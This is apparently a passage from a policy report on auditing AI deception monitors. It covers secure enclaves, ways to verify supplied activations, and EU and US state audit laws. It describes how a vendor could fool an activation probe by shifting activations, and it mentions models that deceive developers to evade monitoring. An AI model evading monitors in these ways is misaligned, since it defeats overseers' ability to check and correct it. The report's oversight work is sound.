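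Neither arrangement hides the auditor's texts from the company. A secure enclave could, because it is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The company would load its model, the auditor would load the texts and the probe, and only the agreed results would come out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined and Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, they tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep both sides' data private, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. They judged homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, far from ready for modern language models.

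On-site work or a limited interface is probably enough for an anchor pass or a test of error rates. Anchors need no labels, so the company learns little from seeing them. Enclaves matter more for secret test sets and for probes that a regulator wants to reuse.

### Checking that the activations are genuine

An auditor who receives a file of activations can't tell from the file alone which model produced them. The vendor could have used an older model, read the wrong layer by mistake or altered the numbers. No published method seems to be designed specifically to verify supplied activations, but an auditor could combine several checks.

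1. Identify the weights. The vendor computes a cryptographic hash, a secure kind of checksum, from the file of weights. Tlaie and Farrell propose checking such hashes before an evaluation starts, to prevent a vendor from substituting a safer model.
2. Compare that model with the public one. A hash can't show which file customers are using. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AAL-2 auditors to develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour and look for them in the deployed product.
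3. Rerun a random sample. The auditor picks texts after the vendor has delivered the activations, then watches the vendor's machine process them again using the identified weights.
4. Continue the calculation. The vendor loads the supplied activations for all of a text's tokens at the chosen layer and runs the remaining layers. The predicted next token should match the deployed model's prediction for the same text.

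The second check can take hundreds of queries. If the audited model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the deployed model does so 60% of the time, an auditor would need about 360 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A real difference might also come from a safety filter or a hidden instruction in the product, so the auditor would need to ask for an explanation before making an accusation.

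For the third check, if a vendor has falsified a share f of the activations, the chance that a random sample of n texts contains none of them is about

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% are false, a sample of 100 texts has a 0.6% chance of including none of them. If 1% are false, that chance rises to 37%, and the auditor needs about 300 texts to bring it below 5%.

The fourth check would catch most activations from the wrong model or layer, but a vendor that knew the probe's weights could defeat it by shifting each activation along the probe's direction just enough to lower the score. The predictions would hardly change if the later layers made little use of that direction. Auditors should therefore keep the probe secret until they have the activations.

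Live scores need a different test. An auditor could open ordinary customer accounts and send texts with known labels. If the certificate states a recall of 80%, the vendor's monitor should flag about 40 of 50 harmful texts.

Stronger proof may become possible later. A zero-knowledge proof would let a vendor show mathematically that a particular model produced the activations without revealing the model's weights, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is unclear whether current methods can scale to the largest models. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would require the hardware to certify what software it was running.

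### What the law requires

| Text | What it does | Does it reach activations? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Lets the European Commission evaluate models | Not by name, but the wording is broad enough |
| EU Code of Practice | Sets evaluation duties for companies that sign it | Yes for in-house evaluators, unclear for outside ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Not by name |
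| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to set criteria for verification organisations | No |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register from 2029 | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a feasibility study | No |

The European Commission has the strongest power to require access. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to investigate systemic risks or to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough. It may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since this power extends to source code, it probably covers an anchor pass too. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

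The Code of Practice is more specific, but mainly about a company's own staff. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house evaluators under Appendix 3.4 includes activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate. Outside evaluators must have "appropriate" access, which the Code does not define beyond saying that it may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their own access levels, so on their reading the minimum for outsiders is black-box access. They read Appendix 3.2, which covers getting a model to show its full abilities, as allowing companies to share activations but not requiring them to.

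Apollo Research wants to close this gap with a parity rule. If a company's own evaluators used activations, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show they don't need it. The same would apply to any interface the company uses to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo suggests that governments could introduce this rule through guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access under Appendix 3.5. An industry standard, AEF-1, already calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An auditor assessing internal signs of deception could cite that phrase when asking for activations, but AEF-1 can't compel a company to agree.

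Illinois was the third American state to impose transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit duty applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which could be less than the cost of an AAL-2 audit, and $3 million for later ones.

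The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed seven weeks before the bill was signed, gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work but doesn't mention activations. Auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, mainly whether it has followed a framework it wrote itself. If that framework relies on an activation monitor, an auditor can argue that checking compliance requires the monitor's scores and some activations. The argument is much weaker if the framework doesn't rely on one, so a developer could avoid the question of access by leaving monitors out of its framework.

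The amendment also requires developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, usually within 72 hours of learning the facts. As with METR's incident counts, the developers that monitor most closely may have the most to report.

Without further rules, these audits are unlikely to produce a common monitor. Each developer hires its own auditor, and the amendment refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Two auditors could meet those standards with different methods and produce results that nobody can compare.

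California concentrated on the auditors. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September. The first (text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must propose the metrics and methods they intend to use. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and these groups could be a good place to agree on a common test. However, the law does not require any developer to undergo an audit. Earlier versions would have given developers of certified models some legal protection against injury claims. The enacted law only makes an audit relevant evidence in such a case.

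The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with state AI law to register, starting in 2029. Registered auditors must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. An auditor who advertised a deception monitor as accurate would have to explain how they know, though they could redact trade secrets from the explanation.

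Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to examine whether to create a framework for organisations that assess AI models against safety standards and, if it recommends one, to consider licensing those organisations. The Assembly's *Chapter 426* set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California bills, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that a licensing bill could follow in early 2027.

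Federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois General Assembly's amendment lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, if the state designates that law and it requires equivalent independent audits. Apollo Research also proposes using sections 1533 and 1535 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act to standardise the evaluation of AI that the government buys for high-stakes uses. An agency could then make access to activations a condition of sale, but this would bind only companies that want the contract.

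### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Under the Illinois and California laws, a company can pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this rule is necessary but too weak, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They note that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require payment from a source other than the company being audited.

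Auditors will find it harder to stay independent because there are few frontier developers. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees often counts as a threat to its independence. An auditor whose only clients were five AI companies would get at least 20% of its fees from the largest, and it would need at least seven clients to keep each one under 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. Many experts also own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

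Staff who move between auditors and companies create a similar problem. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have prohibited auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version prohibits individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It kept a 12-month restriction on people auditing matters they had worked on for the company.

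AB 1405 also prohibits auditors from evaluating their own work. An outside firm that trains a probe for a vendor could not audit that probe if the vendor relies on it as a safety control. Few organisations know how to build good probes, so the rule could disqualify some of the best-qualified auditors. A probe that an auditor trained solely for use in its own audit would probably not cause this problem, because the vendor would not be using it.

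Several of the organisations that want deeper access would also benefit from it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Apollo Research tests models for the leading developers. Their experience helps them see what evaluators lack, but they also have a stake in how large the auditing business becomes. Regulators therefore have reason to ask for evidence that each kind of access improves results.

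The last dispute is over what the public and the regulator will see. Under the Illinois General Assembly's amendment, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. If a developer treated a monitor's layer, threshold or error rates as trade secrets, even the regulator might be unable to compare that monitor with another company's.

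In California, the auditor must list in its report any material gaps in the information or access it had. The list would include a company's refusal to supply activations, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.
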